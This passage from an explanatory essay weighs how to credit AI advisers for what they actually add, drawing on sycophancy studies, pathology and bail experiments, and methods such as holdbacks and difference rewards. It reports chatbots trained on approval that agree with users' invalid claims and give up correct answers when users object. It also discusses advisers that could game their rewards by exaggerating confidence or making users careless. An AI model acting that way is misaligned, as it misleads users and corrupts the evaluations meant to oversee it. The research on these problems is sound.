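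Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, so the hearts did little to reward accuracy. They did not measure whether the chatbot endorsed more false claims. The experiment shows that training on approval can make a chatbot more popular while lowering its helpfulness score, but not that agreeing with users caused the drop.

### Do people prefer agreement in general?

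Human raters may prefer agreement less than this suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of human choices between chatbot answers. An AI grader rated how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched the majority human judgment on 92% of the examples checked.

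In three datasets, people preferred the more agreeable of two answers more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points of comparisons in HH-RLHF, where paid workers chose the more helpful answer. It was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected choices from people in five countries.

Some of this preference is reasonable, because many users are right. The differences were often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user made a valid factual claim. But when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 points in favour in HH-RLHF and 2.3 points against in Community Alignment. The collections differed in their people, questions and instructions, so it is hard to say what caused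 the contrast.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them because they generally prefer agreement, but they did not train any models on these choices. A reward model might learn from many valid claims to score agreement highly, then do the same for invalid claims. The amplification that Shapira and colleagues describe could also turn a small preference into a larger change in behaviour.

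The problem can appear without human raters. In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model on scores from an AI judge. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had another AI write grading instructions for each. The judge's instructions for social harmony were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

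After training, models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests when their judge had emphasized one of these values, 36.9% when it had favoured the opposite value, and 37.9% when it had been neutral. The effect was modest, even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Values picked at random had effects in both directions.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can also become more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objects, even if its training examples have nothing to do with agreement. Developers often use one model, called a teacher, to generate the examples that train another, and the effect depends on which teacher they use. Removing sycophantic answers from the training data might not be enough to prevent it.

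### When the model knows who is asking

A chatbot can also become more agreeable without further training. In their third experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed by a message from that user. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect.

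A profile gives the model more information about what the user already thinks, like the glimpse of the manager's opinion in the yes-men model. Training may have taught these models to use it to please people, but this experiment can't show that because it didn't compare models with different training. The users were synthetic, and the researchers designed their messages to invite agreement, so the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

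Some of what looks like an effort to please may have a different cause. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models also change their answers to match claims from outside sources. When the user and an outside source supported different wrong answers, the models gave the outside source's answer more often. If approval-seeking were the only cause, they should have given the user's answer more often. The researchers suggest that models give too much weight to whatever appears in the conversation, including the user's opinion. If so, changing how developers collect users' ratings would solve only part of the problem.

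### Approving an answer and acting on it

People's ratings of an answer don't always match whether they act on it. Suppose two users each plan to quit a job to start a business. One chatbot praises the first user's plan and gets a thumbs-up, but the user stays in the job. Another chatbot warns the second user that the plan will probably fail and gets a thumbs-down, but the user stays in the job because of the warning. A reward for approval favours the first chatbot, while a reward for acceptance favours the second, the only one that changed a decision.

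The two rewards can therefore teach different things. A reward for approval encourages pleasant answers, even if nobody uses them. Rewarding acceptance encourages advice that people will follow, so it can favour an adviser that recommends what they would have chosen anyway, as in the example with 1,000 decisions. This can happen even if people don't enjoy being agreed with.

| Evidence | What people did | What it bears on |
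|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, GitHub Copilot and Mozannar and colleagues | Accepted or rejected code | Acting |
| Cursor Composer | Kept edits, or complained about the result | Both |
| GPT-4o update | Gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Approval |
| Han and colleagues | Reacted with a heart | Approval |
| Preference data in Shapira and colleagues and in Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Chose between answers | Approval |
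| AI judges and user profiles in Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Nothing, since no users took part | Neither |

The evidence that training increases agreement with users' mistakes comes mainly from models rewarded for approval, while the evidence on acceptance comes from programming tools. None of these projects rewarded a model when someone followed its advice on a decision such as which drug to prescribe. There is still strong reason to expect echoing in such decisions, because a model rewarded only when its advice is accepted can earn more by recommending what the person already favors. However, accepting a line of code takes one keystroke and is easy to undo, whereas a doctor who changes a prescription takes on more risk and may be much harder to persuade. That difficulty would make agreeing with the doctor an even safer way for the model to earn its reward.

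## Is advice that only confirms a decision worth anything?

Advice that confirms a decision can be valuable even though it doesn't change the answer. If the adviser reached its view independently, its agreement is evidence that the decision is right. In the example with 1,000 decisions, the person alone is right 70% of the time, but is right in 560 of the 620 cases (90%) where the informative adviser agrees.

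Advice that only confirms a choice can still affect how sure people are, and so whether they check the choice, how soon they act on it and whether they stand by it when someone objects. Scoring the adviser only on whether it changed the choice would give it no credit for those 620 cases, even if it had these effects.

### What people can do with more certainty

Suppose a person can order a test that costs $100 and always reveals the right option, while a wrong decision costs $500. If the person has a 70% chance of being right, acting without the test costs an average of $150 (30% of $500), so they should order it every time. If an independent adviser agrees with them, that average falls to $48, so they should skip the test. If the adviser disagrees, the test is still worth buying.

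Over 1,000 decisions, testing every time costs $100,000. With the independent adviser, the person orders 380 tests and makes 60 mistakes, for a total cost of $68,000. All of the $32,000 saving comes from cases where the adviser agreed, because the person would have ordered the test in the other cases anyway. Counting only right decisions would show 60 new mistakes but leave out the 620 tests saved.

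The saving depends on how much a mistake would cost. Below $333, the person wouldn't order the test even without an adviser. Above about $1,033, they should order it even after the adviser agrees.

An adviser's agreement can also help someone keep to a sound decision under pressure. Suppose a colleague objects who is right 75% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to anyone else's. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a person without an adviser is right falls from 70% to 44%, so they should defer to the colleague. If an independent adviser had already agreed with them, the chance falls from 90% to 76%, so they should keep to the decision.

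These benefits count as contribution if "the decision" includes what the person does next. Suppose Emma's doctor has settled on bupropion but would normally wait a week for a psychiatrist's opinion. If the software's agreement leads the doctor to prescribe it today, the contribution is the effect of the extra week of treatment on Emma. If the doctor would have prescribed it today anyway, the contribution is zero, because Emma's treatment is the same. The doctor may still feel reassured, which has some value, as does the typing time that a code suggestion saves.

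Some evidence suggests that a second opinion can be useful even when it does not improve accuracy. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) showed online workers an AI's prediction and asked them whether film reviews were positive or negative. Adding a second opinion from another person did not significantly change the workers' accuracy, but it made them more confident in the decisions they got right. That could help them choose which decisions to check, although they also took longer to decide.

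### The cost of trusting an echo

An echoing adviser agrees in all 1,000 cases, including the 300 where the person is wrong, so its agreement leaves the person's chance of being right at 70%. But someone who mistakes it for the independent adviser will think the chance is 90% every time and skip every test.

| Adviser | Tests ordered | Wrong decisions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | $100,000 |
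| Independent | 380 | 60 | $68,000 |
| Echo that the person believes is independent | 0 | 300 | $150,000 |

Each skipped test loses an average of $50, because it saves the $100 price but adds $150 in expected mistakes. It seems to save $52 because the expected mistakes appear to cost only $48. If a wrong decision cost $1,000, skipping the test would lose an average of $200 but still look slightly worthwhile. The echo's contribution is now negative, even though it never changed the person's original choice.

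Warning people about echoes helps, but may not be enough. If the person thinks there is an even chance that the adviser is an echo, its agreement should raise their estimate of being right to 78%, which is too high if it is an echo. They would then correctly order the test when a mistake costs $500, but wrongly skip it when a mistake costs $400. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of whole conversations. Even a perfectly rational user can become dangerously confident in a false belief, and the risk remains when the user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic or when the chatbot never makes false claims.

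A user who counted how often an adviser agreed with them could detect one that only echoed their choices, because the independent adviser in the example would agree ten times in a row less than 1% of the time. But few people keep count, and an echoing adviser that occasionally disagreed would be harder to detect.

### False confirmation in pathology

*False confirmation* occurs when wrong advice reinforces a judgment that was already wrong. *When two wrongs don't make a right* takes the term from a study by Rosenbacke, in which physicians used an AI to help assess the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of them changed a wrong diagnosis after the AI confirmed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors. But the physicians would probably have made most of those errors without the AI.

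The pathology experiment asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Overestimates can harm patients, because a genetic test may miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts first worked alone, then saw the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In each round, they had a ten-second timer for half of the images. The researchers used a real model's mistakes rather than invented ones, and looked for cases where the model and the expert had erred in the same direction.

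In these cases, for each extra percentage point between the AI's estimate and the expert's original one, the final estimate was 0.61 points further from the AI's. An expert who always moved 39% of the way towards the AI's estimate would produce the same figure, so it does not by itself show that experts resisted being contradicted. The researchers recognised this problem and also estimated how much weight experts gave to each number.

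| AI's estimate | Weight on AI's estimate | Weight on expert's own | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 15 points of the expert's, and wrong in the same direction | 0.60 | 0.25 | 3.87 |
| More than 15 points away | 0.43 | 0.47 | 3.24 |

The researchers conclude that the AI triggered confirmation bias. The pattern fits that explanation, but the evidence is fairly weak. The top row has only 78 cases and the bottom row has 139. Both rows include only cases where the final estimate was still wrong, so they leave out every expert who corrected the mistake. When two estimates are close, it is also hard to tell which one the expert relied on. The rows contain different images, and the gap in confidence may arise as much from experts becoming less sure when the AI disagreed as from their becoming falsely sure when it agreed.

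The researchers expected time pressure to worsen the bias. Instead, the figure, which was 0.61 across all cases, was 0.65 without the timer and 0.56 with it, and they concluded that time pressure had weakened the bias. But the experts also relied more on the AI in general when timed, which would lower the figure by itself. The researchers add that the experts came from an existing professional network and that a countdown for each image is unlike the pressure of a heavy workload.

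The AI in this experiment made its own mistakes rather than repeating the experts', though some happened to match. The experiment didn't test whether confirmation stops people from checking. A pathologist who doubts an estimate can count the cells by hand, which is more accurate but too slow for routine use. False confirmation would do the most harm if it discouraged the pathologist from counting when a count was needed.

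### What agreeable chatbots do to confidence

Experiments with chatbots come closer to testing advice that only confirms a decision, because researchers can instruct a chatbot to support whatever the user thinks. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 people try to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated how likely the guess was to be right. An AI then showed them two more sets, and they guessed and rated again after each. The rule was that all three numbers were even.

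| How the AI chose the sets | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

A perfectly rational person could make the same mistake. Suppose someone thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers that go up by two" or "any even numbers", and that one in ten sets of even numbers goes up by two. If they then see two more sets that go up by two, such as 8-10-12, their odds for the narrower rule rise to 100 to 1. But if the AI chose those sets to fit the person's guess, they are no evidence for it, and the odds should stay at 1 to 1. Batista and Griffiths prove that when examples are chosen this way, rational users get no closer to the truth on average,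 while each becomes surer of their own guess.

The task was abstract and low-stakes, and there was no group without an AI. In the random group, 16.1% of people gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% in the group whose sets fitted their guesses. Even so, the large drop in confidence is informative. Most people who saw random sets still missed the rule, but they had good reason to keep looking.

A chatbot that mostly agrees with people can still change their minds. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 US adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in shares or give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided without a chat or talked to one of two chatbots first. The ordinary chatbot favoured their side, with 62% of its arguments supporting it. Yet on average it moved people away from their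 initial leanings, and their errors fell by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. It probably raised enough points people had overlooked to outweigh its tendency to agree with them.

The other chatbot had instructions to help people feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward. On average, their choices were about the same as without a chat, but they became more confident in their original leaning. The difference in confidence between people who leaned opposite ways grew by 0.12 standard deviations. In their homophily study, Fogliato and colleagues found something similar when an algorithm agreed with people more often.

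Agreement may have a larger effect on personal disputes. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with either an agreeable chatbot or one that didn't automatically take their side. On a seven-point scale, those with the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and were about 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. They also trusted the chatbot more. This comparison had no group without a chatbot, so the difference may partly come from the less agreeable one making people reconsider.

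*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports more mixed results. In the study, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of a chatbot. Average changes in confidence did not differ significantly between versions. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with a version told to put accuracy before agreement, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary chatbot. But it also fell in 9.7% of discussions with the most sycophantic version, so more agreement did not consistently prevent drops in confidence. Users rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

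Agreeable chatbots can therefore make people surer without improving their decisions, but the effect varies with the task and the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues come closest to showing that this confidence changes what people do next, though they measured whether people intended to apologise, not whether they did. The loss from skipping a test has been calculated but not observed, because none of these experiments gave people a test they could skip.

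### When agreement deserves credit

An adviser's agreement is evidence that a person is right only if the adviser is more likely to agree when the person is right than when the person is wrong. The next table compares four advisers for someone who is right 70% of the time. The adviser with shared mistakes comes from the earlier example in which both were right in 660 cases and both wrong in 160.

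| Adviser | Agrees when the person is right | Agrees when the person is wrong | Chance that a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Right 80% of the time, but shares many of the person's mistakes | 94% | 53% | 80% |
| Disagrees at random one time in five | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Echo | 100% | 100% | 70% |

An adviser's agreement is useful only if the adviser could have disagreed, but the adviser that disagrees at random shows that this isn't enough. Accuracy isn't enough either, because the two advisers at the top are equally accurate, yet agreement is much less useful from the one that shares the person's mistakes. With the $100 test and $500 mistakes, that adviser would save the person only $2,000 over 1,000 decisions, compared with $32,000 for the independent one.

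An adviser should therefore get credit for confirming a decision only if it could have disagreed and did not copy its mistakes from the user. The credit should equal the value of whatever the user did differently as a result. Many chatbots may not qualify because users tell them what they think before asking for advice. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, for example, the chatbot was much more likely to list a physician's diagnoses if it had received them first.

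## How can an adviser be credited only for what it adds?

To credit an adviser fairly, an evaluator has to compare what people decided after seeing a recommendation with what they would have decided without it. Evaluators can do this by recording people's initial judgments or by withholding the advice in some cases. Developers can then use the comparison as a reward to train an adviser to make recommendations only when they are likely to help.

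### Recording the initial judgment

The simplest method is to ask people for their decision, show them the recommendation and ask again. The evaluator scores only the cases where the recommendation differed from the first decision. In the example with 1,000 decisions, the informative adviser disagreed with the person 380 times. It corrected 96 mistakes and caused 28, so it gets 68 points. An echoing adviser never disagrees, so it gets no points.

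A low score can mean that the advice was poor or that the person used it badly. People can use advice badly by switching too often or too seldom, or by switching in the wrong cases, and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the two. Its *reliance level* is the switch fraction described earlier, which ignores cases of agreement. In the example, it is 33% (124 switches in 380 disagreements).

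They compare the real person with an ideal one who always picks whichever answer is more likely to be right, given the details of the case. Suppose those details divide the 380 disagreements into 200 where the adviser is right 90% of the time and 180 where it is right a third of the time. The ideal person would switch to the adviser's answer in all of the 200 and none of the 180. If allowed only 124 switches, the ideal person would make them all among the 200.

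| Decision-maker | Switches | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Person without advice | 0 | 700 |
| Real person with advice | 124 | 768 |
| Ideal person limited to 124 switches | 124 | 799 |
| Someone who always follows the adviser | 380 | 800 |
| Ideal person | 200 | 860 |

The real person makes 92 fewer right decisions than the ideal one. The person loses about 61 of these by switching too rarely (*reliance loss*) and about 31 by switching in the wrong cases (*discrimination loss*). Encouraging the person to trust the adviser more could recover some of the 61, but recovering the 31 would require information about when the adviser tends to be wrong. The adviser could have added 160 right decisions but added only 68, so much of its low score is due to how the person used it.

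Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from three earlier experiments. In one, people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made them follow the AI too readily. People did follow it more often than the ideal person would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal person would have gained little from their opinions. That experiment could therefore provide little evidence on whether people and an AI do better together.

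The ideal person's score is difficult to estimate because almost every case is unique. With only one example of each, it is always possible to pick the right answer once the outcome is known, so the estimate is too high. Guo and colleagues use this figure as an upper limit and get a lower one by grouping similar cases. The method also assumes that people end up with either their own answer or the AI's, so it doesn't suit decisions about doses or cases where a doctor drops sertraline for a third drug.

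Asking for two decisions takes time, and people's reluctance to abandon a first answer can make the adviser look less useful than it is. Carelessness about the first answer makes it look more useful. If the person in the example got only 650 answers right at first because they expected help, but still finished with 768, the adviser would get credit for 118 right decisions instead of 68. One remedy is to make some first answers final, without telling people in advance which ones.

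Careful first answers can also change after long exposure to advice. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), online workers predicted how likely criminal defendants were to violate the terms of their release. Workers without advice put the risk at zero in 10.5% of predictions, and these predictions were more accurate than the rest. Another group saw an algorithm's estimate after each prediction. The algorithm never predicted zero, and those workers almost stopped predicting zero in their first answers.

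After months of advice, a person's recorded initial judgment may differ from what they would have thought if the system had never existed. An adviser scored against that judgment is not credited for what it taught people or blamed for the bad habits it spread.

### Withholding the advice at random

A *holdback* is a randomly chosen set of cases in which the system produces a recommendation but doesn't show it. The difference in average outcomes between cases with and without the advice is the adviser's average contribution. Decision-makers don't have to give an answer before seeing the advice. If the outcome includes costs such as tests and delays, the comparison also captures the value of advice that only confirms a decision.

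The bail trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues used this design in 1,891 first-arrest cases. They count a release as a mistake if the person then gets into trouble, for example by missing a court date or committing a crime. They count cash bail as a mistake if the person would have stayed out of trouble if released without it, which nobody can observe.

Random assignment gets around the problem by making the two groups of arrestees alike on average, so the same number in each, *N* per 1,000, would have stayed out of trouble if released. *N* is unknown, but comparing the groups cancels it out. The table shows how, with invented figures per 1,000 arrestees.

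| | Released and stayed out of trouble | Released and got into trouble | Unnecessary cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge doesn't see the recommendation | 600 | 150 | *N* − 600 |
| Judge sees the recommendation | 605 | 135 | *N* − 605 |

Seeing the recommendation prevents 15 bad releases and 5 unnecessary decisions to impose cash bail, whatever *N* is. The evaluator therefore knows that judges made 20 fewer mistakes, without knowing how many they made in total. An evaluator who thinks one kind of mistake is worse can weight the two changes differently.

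The real trial found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy. Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the algorithm had made the decisions alone. They could calculate only upper and lower limits, because nobody knows how the people the judge didn't release would have behaved if the algorithm had released them. Even so, the algorithm alone would clearly have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. Under the best rule they found for when to show the recommendation, the judge would have seen it in only a few high-risk cases, and the error rate for new crimes would have fallen by about 1 percentage point. They describe these results as an illustration because the trial's data were not yet complete.

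The design also requires that the arrestee not know whether the judge saw the recommendation, since knowing could directly affect the arrestee's behaviour. A recommendation in one case must also not influence decisions in others. If judges apply what they learn from recommendations to the holdback cases, the two groups become more alike and the adviser's contribution looks smaller than it is.

Outcomes also have to be measured the same way in both groups. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch at Spotify, the music-streaming company. When the app shows a recommendation, Spotify counts a stream only if it follows within minutes or hours. In the holdback group, it counts streams over two days, because people take longer to find music for themselves. Suppose 30% of listeners play an album within hours of seeing it recommended,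 and 35% of the holdback group play it within two days. Comparing those figures suggests that the recommendation reduced the share of listeners who played the album by 5 percentage points. But if 45% of those who saw the recommendation played the album within two days, it increased that share by 10 points.

### Rewarding the difference

If the evaluator knows the decision-maker's initial judgment and how both options would have turned out, it can set the adviser's reward in each case equal to the adviser's contribution.

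Researchers who train several programs to work as a team use a similar *difference reward*. Each program's reward is the team's score minus the score the team would have had if that program had taken a default action. For an adviser, the default is to leave the decision-maker's initial judgment unchanged.

If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the adviser gets 1 for correcting a mistake, -1 for causing one and 0 otherwise. It no longer matters whether rewards are limited to accepted recommendations, because the adviser gets 0 either way when the decision-maker rejects a recommendation and keeps their initial judgment.

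The difference reward also needs much less data than a holdback. Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the informative adviser's gain of 6.8 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. The number of cases needed is approximately

7.85 × variance ÷ 0.068².

For a holdback, the variance is the sum of the variances of outcomes with and without advice, or 0.768 × 0.232 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.388, so the evaluator needs about 660 cases in each group. For the difference reward, the variance is 0.124 − 0.068² = 0.119, where 0.124 is the share of cases with a switch. About 200 cases are enough because the evaluator compares each case with itself, which removes the risk that one group gets easier cases by chance. Only about 25 of the 200 would be switches, and the evaluator needs to check outcomes only for those.

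Subtracting a baseline doesn't change which adviser scores higher, as long as the advisers face the same cases and can't affect the baseline. Initial judgments are right in 700 of the 1,000 cases whichever adviser the person has. Subtracting those 700 turns the informative adviser's 768 into 68 and the echo's 700 into 0, so the gap is still 68. But the reward for each case becomes less noisy, because the adviser no longer earns a point whenever the person was going to be right anyway, and a model can learn from fewer examples. For the informative adviser, the variance of the reward falls from 0.178 to 0.119. If the person switched in only 10% of the cases where the adviser was right and 5% of those where it was wrong, the variance would fall from 0.203 to 0.031.

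The baseline can be inaccurate, provided the evaluator subtracts it in every case. Suppose sertraline works for 60% of patients like Emma and bupropion for 55%, but the evaluator estimates only 50% for sertraline. If the evaluator gives zero when the doctor keeps sertraline and subtracts the estimate only after a switch, the adviser earns an average of 0.05 for persuading doctors to switch to the worse drug. If the evaluator subtracts the estimate either way, the adviser earns an average of 0.10 when the doctor keeps sertraline and 0.05 when the doctor switches, so it learns not to recommend the switch.

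Over time, an adviser can raise its own score by making people careless or dependent, because this worsens the initial judgments that serve as the baseline. Evaluators can guard against this by taking the baseline from people who have never used the system.

Researchers at Amazon used a predicted baseline because nobody can ask shoppers for an initial judgment. *Mitigating Targeting Bias in Content Recommendation with Causal Bandits* (Zhao, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that ranks content from different teams for display on Amazon's shopping pages. The system credited each piece of content with everything valuable that customers did in, for example, the 100 minutes after seeing it. Some teams showed their content only to customers who already spent more than average, which made that content look especially effective.

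The researchers trained a model to predict what customers would do without seeing the content. They subtracted this prediction from what customers did after seeing it, and trained the ranking system on the remainder. Subtracting a baseline can and should change the ranking here, because each piece of content is shown to different customers. In a sample of six pieces, one shown only to high-value customers had the highest average reward, 7.70, but an estimated effect of 0.15. Another, open to all customers, had an average reward of 6.14 and an estimated effect of 0.24.

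Zhao and colleagues tried two sources of data for the baseline: a small share of visits in which Amazon hid the recommendations at random, and ordinary visits in which the customer never scrolled far enough to see them. The second source doesn't require Amazon to hide anything, but the random data gave baselines 5% to 10% lower. They suggest that customers who don't scroll may already know what they want to buy.

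In five live experiments, the new systems raised Amazon's overall measure of customer value by 0.05% to 0.13%, compared with a system trained on the observed reward. At least one version did significantly better in four of the five. In the only direct comparison of the two baselines, the system trained on ordinary visits gained 0.13% and the one trained on random hiding gained 0.05%. Zhao and colleagues think hiding content hurt the second system, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance.

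### Advisers that know when to stay silent

Under a difference reward, an adviser earns the same for staying silent as for agreeing, so it has no reason to speak when it expects to add nothing. Noti and Chen tested an adviser of this kind with 1,096 workers, who each made predictions about 50 defendants. Workers who could receive advice gave their own estimate first, and a separate model then decided whether to show them the algorithm's estimate. Noti and Chen had trained this model on 6,250 earlier predictions to recognise cases where the algorithm was closer to the truth than the person. The model showed the advice in 37% of cases, and it was right about whether to show or withhold it 74% of the time.

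The score in the table is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better. In the last row, the system used the true outcome to decide when to give advice, which no real adviser could do.

| When workers saw the advice | How often they adopted it exactly | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 0.719 |
| Always | 30.5% | 0.770 |
| At random | 68.3% | 0.755 |
| When the model expected it to help | 73.5% | 0.781 |
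| Only when it was closer to the truth | 72.3% | 0.825 |

Selective advice beat constant advice by a small but statistically significant margin. The acceptance rate would again have misled an evaluator, because showing advice at random more than doubled acceptance compared with always showing it, yet the workers' predictions were worse. Noti and Chen call this stronger response to rarer advice a *scarcity effect*. Within the random group, workers who happened to see advice less often also followed it more.

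Selective advice also changed which mistakes people made. Compared with constant advice, it reduced the share of harmless defendants rated high risk from 38% to 23%, but raised the share of actual violators rated low risk from 42% to 51%. Someone who cares mainly about missed violators might prefer constant advice. The participants were online workers, and judges may respond differently.

Noti and Chen's model predicts whether the algorithm is more accurate than the person, but not whether the person will listen. Wolczynski and colleagues include both. Their adviser contradicts an expert only if

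chance of acceptance × expected improvement > cost of the contradiction.

For example, suppose the adviser is 65% sure that the expert has chosen the wrong one of two options, and the expert has a 40% chance of accepting its advice. Accepting would raise the expert's chance of being right from 35% to 65%, so the expected gain is 40% × 30 points, or 12 percentage points. The adviser should speak if dealing with a contradiction is less than 12% as bad as making a wrong decision.

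Tests of the method used real datasets with simulated experts. In one test, missing a case of heart disease counted as three times as bad as a false alarm. The method's adviser added value equal to avoiding 0.122 false alarms per patient, compared with 0.002 for an adviser trained only to be accurate on its own. Its advice led the expert to diagnose heart disease more often, which increased total mistakes by 18% but prevented many missed cases.

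This kind of training favours persuasive advice as well as correct advice. In the simulations, the adviser could exaggerate little because the confidence it reported was the share of past cases in which its rule had been right. A language model that writes its own advice could learn to sound more confident than it should. The difference reward limits this because the adviser loses points when it persuades people to make mistakes, but exaggerating still raises its expected reward whenever the advice is more likely to help than harm.

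### Recommending what people wouldn't have found

A shopping site can do the equivalent by recommending products that people will buy only if they see the recommendation. Sato, Takemori and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation*, show how to train a system to do this on ordinary records, if the site has logged the probability with which it recommended each item to each user.

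Suppose a site has 1,000 keen shoppers and 1,000 others. Without a recommendation, 50% of the keen shoppers and 5% of the others would buy a pair of gloves. A recommendation raises both rates by 5 percentage points. The site recommends the gloves to 90% of the keen shoppers and 10% of the others.

| | Number of shoppers | Purchases | Purchases divided by the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen, saw the recommendation | 900 | 495 | 495 ÷ 0.9 = 550 |
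| Others, saw it | 100 | 10 | 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 |
| Keen, didn't see it | 100 | 50 | 50 ÷ 0.1 = 500 |
| Others, didn't see it | 900 | 45 | 45 ÷ 0.9 = 50 |

In a simple comparison, 50.5% of shoppers who saw the recommendation bought gloves, compared with 9.5% of those who didn't, an apparent effect of 41 percentage points. To correct for the uneven groups, we divide each purchase by the shopper's probability of seeing the recommendation if they saw it, or of not seeing it if they didn't. The weighted totals are 650 purchases with the recommendation and 550 without it. The difference of 100 purchases among 2,000 shoppers gives the true effect, 5 points.

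The correction becomes unstable when a probability is very small. If the site recommends an item to a certain kind of user 1% of the time, one purchase by such a user counts as 100. Sato and colleagues therefore treat very small probabilities as if they were larger, which introduces a little bias but greatly reduces noise. The method can't work if the site always or never recommends an item to some users. In tests on partly simulated data, it ranked products by their true effect better than methods that ignored the uneven groups.

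Vlontzos and colleagues used Spotify's existing holdback to train a recommender with two parts. One predicts the probability that someone will stream an item after seeing it recommended, and the other predicts the probability that they will find it without a recommendation. The researchers couldn't subtract one probability from the other because of the mismatch between hours and days, so the system recommends an item only if the first is high and the second is low.

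In a two-week test on millions of users, adding the second condition cut recommendations by 7.1%. Listening to recommended content changed by −0.37% (95% confidence interval −0.86% to +0.21%). Most of the removed recommendations were therefore probably unnecessary, though a small loss of listening is possible.

Vlontzos and colleagues also conclude that the other 93% of recommendations were already making a difference, but this doesn't follow from the 7.1% figure. That figure depends on the thresholds, which they chose partly to meet a target for reducing recommendations. Many of the other 93% may have gone to people with a moderate chance of finding the music themselves.

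### Would the adviser learn to disagree?

If advisers get no credit for agreeing, they might start to disagree for the sake of it. Whether they do depends on how much credit they lose for harmful switches. Suppose a contrarian adviser always recommends the opposite of the person's initial judgment. In the 1,000 decisions, it is right in the 300 cases where the person is wrong and wrong in the other 700. If the person switches at the same rates as before, 40% when the adviser is right and 20% when it is wrong, the contrarian corrects 120 mistakes and causes 140.

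| Scoring rule | Echoing adviser | Informative adviser | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| All switches | 0 | 124 | 260 |
| Helpful switches only | 0 | 96 | 120 |
| Helpful switches minus half of harmful ones | 0 | 82 | 50 |
| Helpful switches minus harmful ones | 0 | 68 | −20 |

The objection is therefore right about rules that count influence or reward only successful corrections, since both would favour the contrarian over the informative adviser. Deducting half a point for each harmful switch puts the informative adviser first, but still gives the contrarian a positive score even though it makes decisions worse. Only deducting a full point gives it the negative score it deserves. Unlike the proposed penalty for sycophantic chatbots, this rule doesn't penalise agreement, so the adviser has no reason to contradict someone it thinks is right.

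A contrarian can sometimes deserve a positive score, because its disagreement makes a discerning person think again. If the person switched in only 10% of the cases where the adviser was wrong, the contrarian would correct 120 mistakes and cause 70. But it would also disagree with the person 1,000 times. If each disagreement subtracted a tenth as much from the score as a wrong decision, the contrarian's score would fall from 50 to −50, while the informative adviser's would fall from 82 to 44.

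When some mistakes are worse than others, the charge should reflect that. In the heart disease simulation, a missed case was three times as bad as a false alarm, so advising an expert to diagnose disease was worthwhile whenever that advice had more than a 25% chance of being right. The adviser's contradictions could therefore be worthwhile even though only 35% of them were right.

An evaluator can penalise an adviser in full for the harm it causes only if that harm is visible. When a judge switches from release to cash bail, the evaluator can't see whether the bail was unnecessary. An evaluator who counted only visible mistakes would see the crimes that followed release but not the unnecessary bail, and would favour an adviser that always recommended bail. A holdback, in which judges decide some cases without the advice, would reveal the problem, because fewer people would be released and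 stay out of trouble when judges saw the advice than when they didn't.

### Choosing a method

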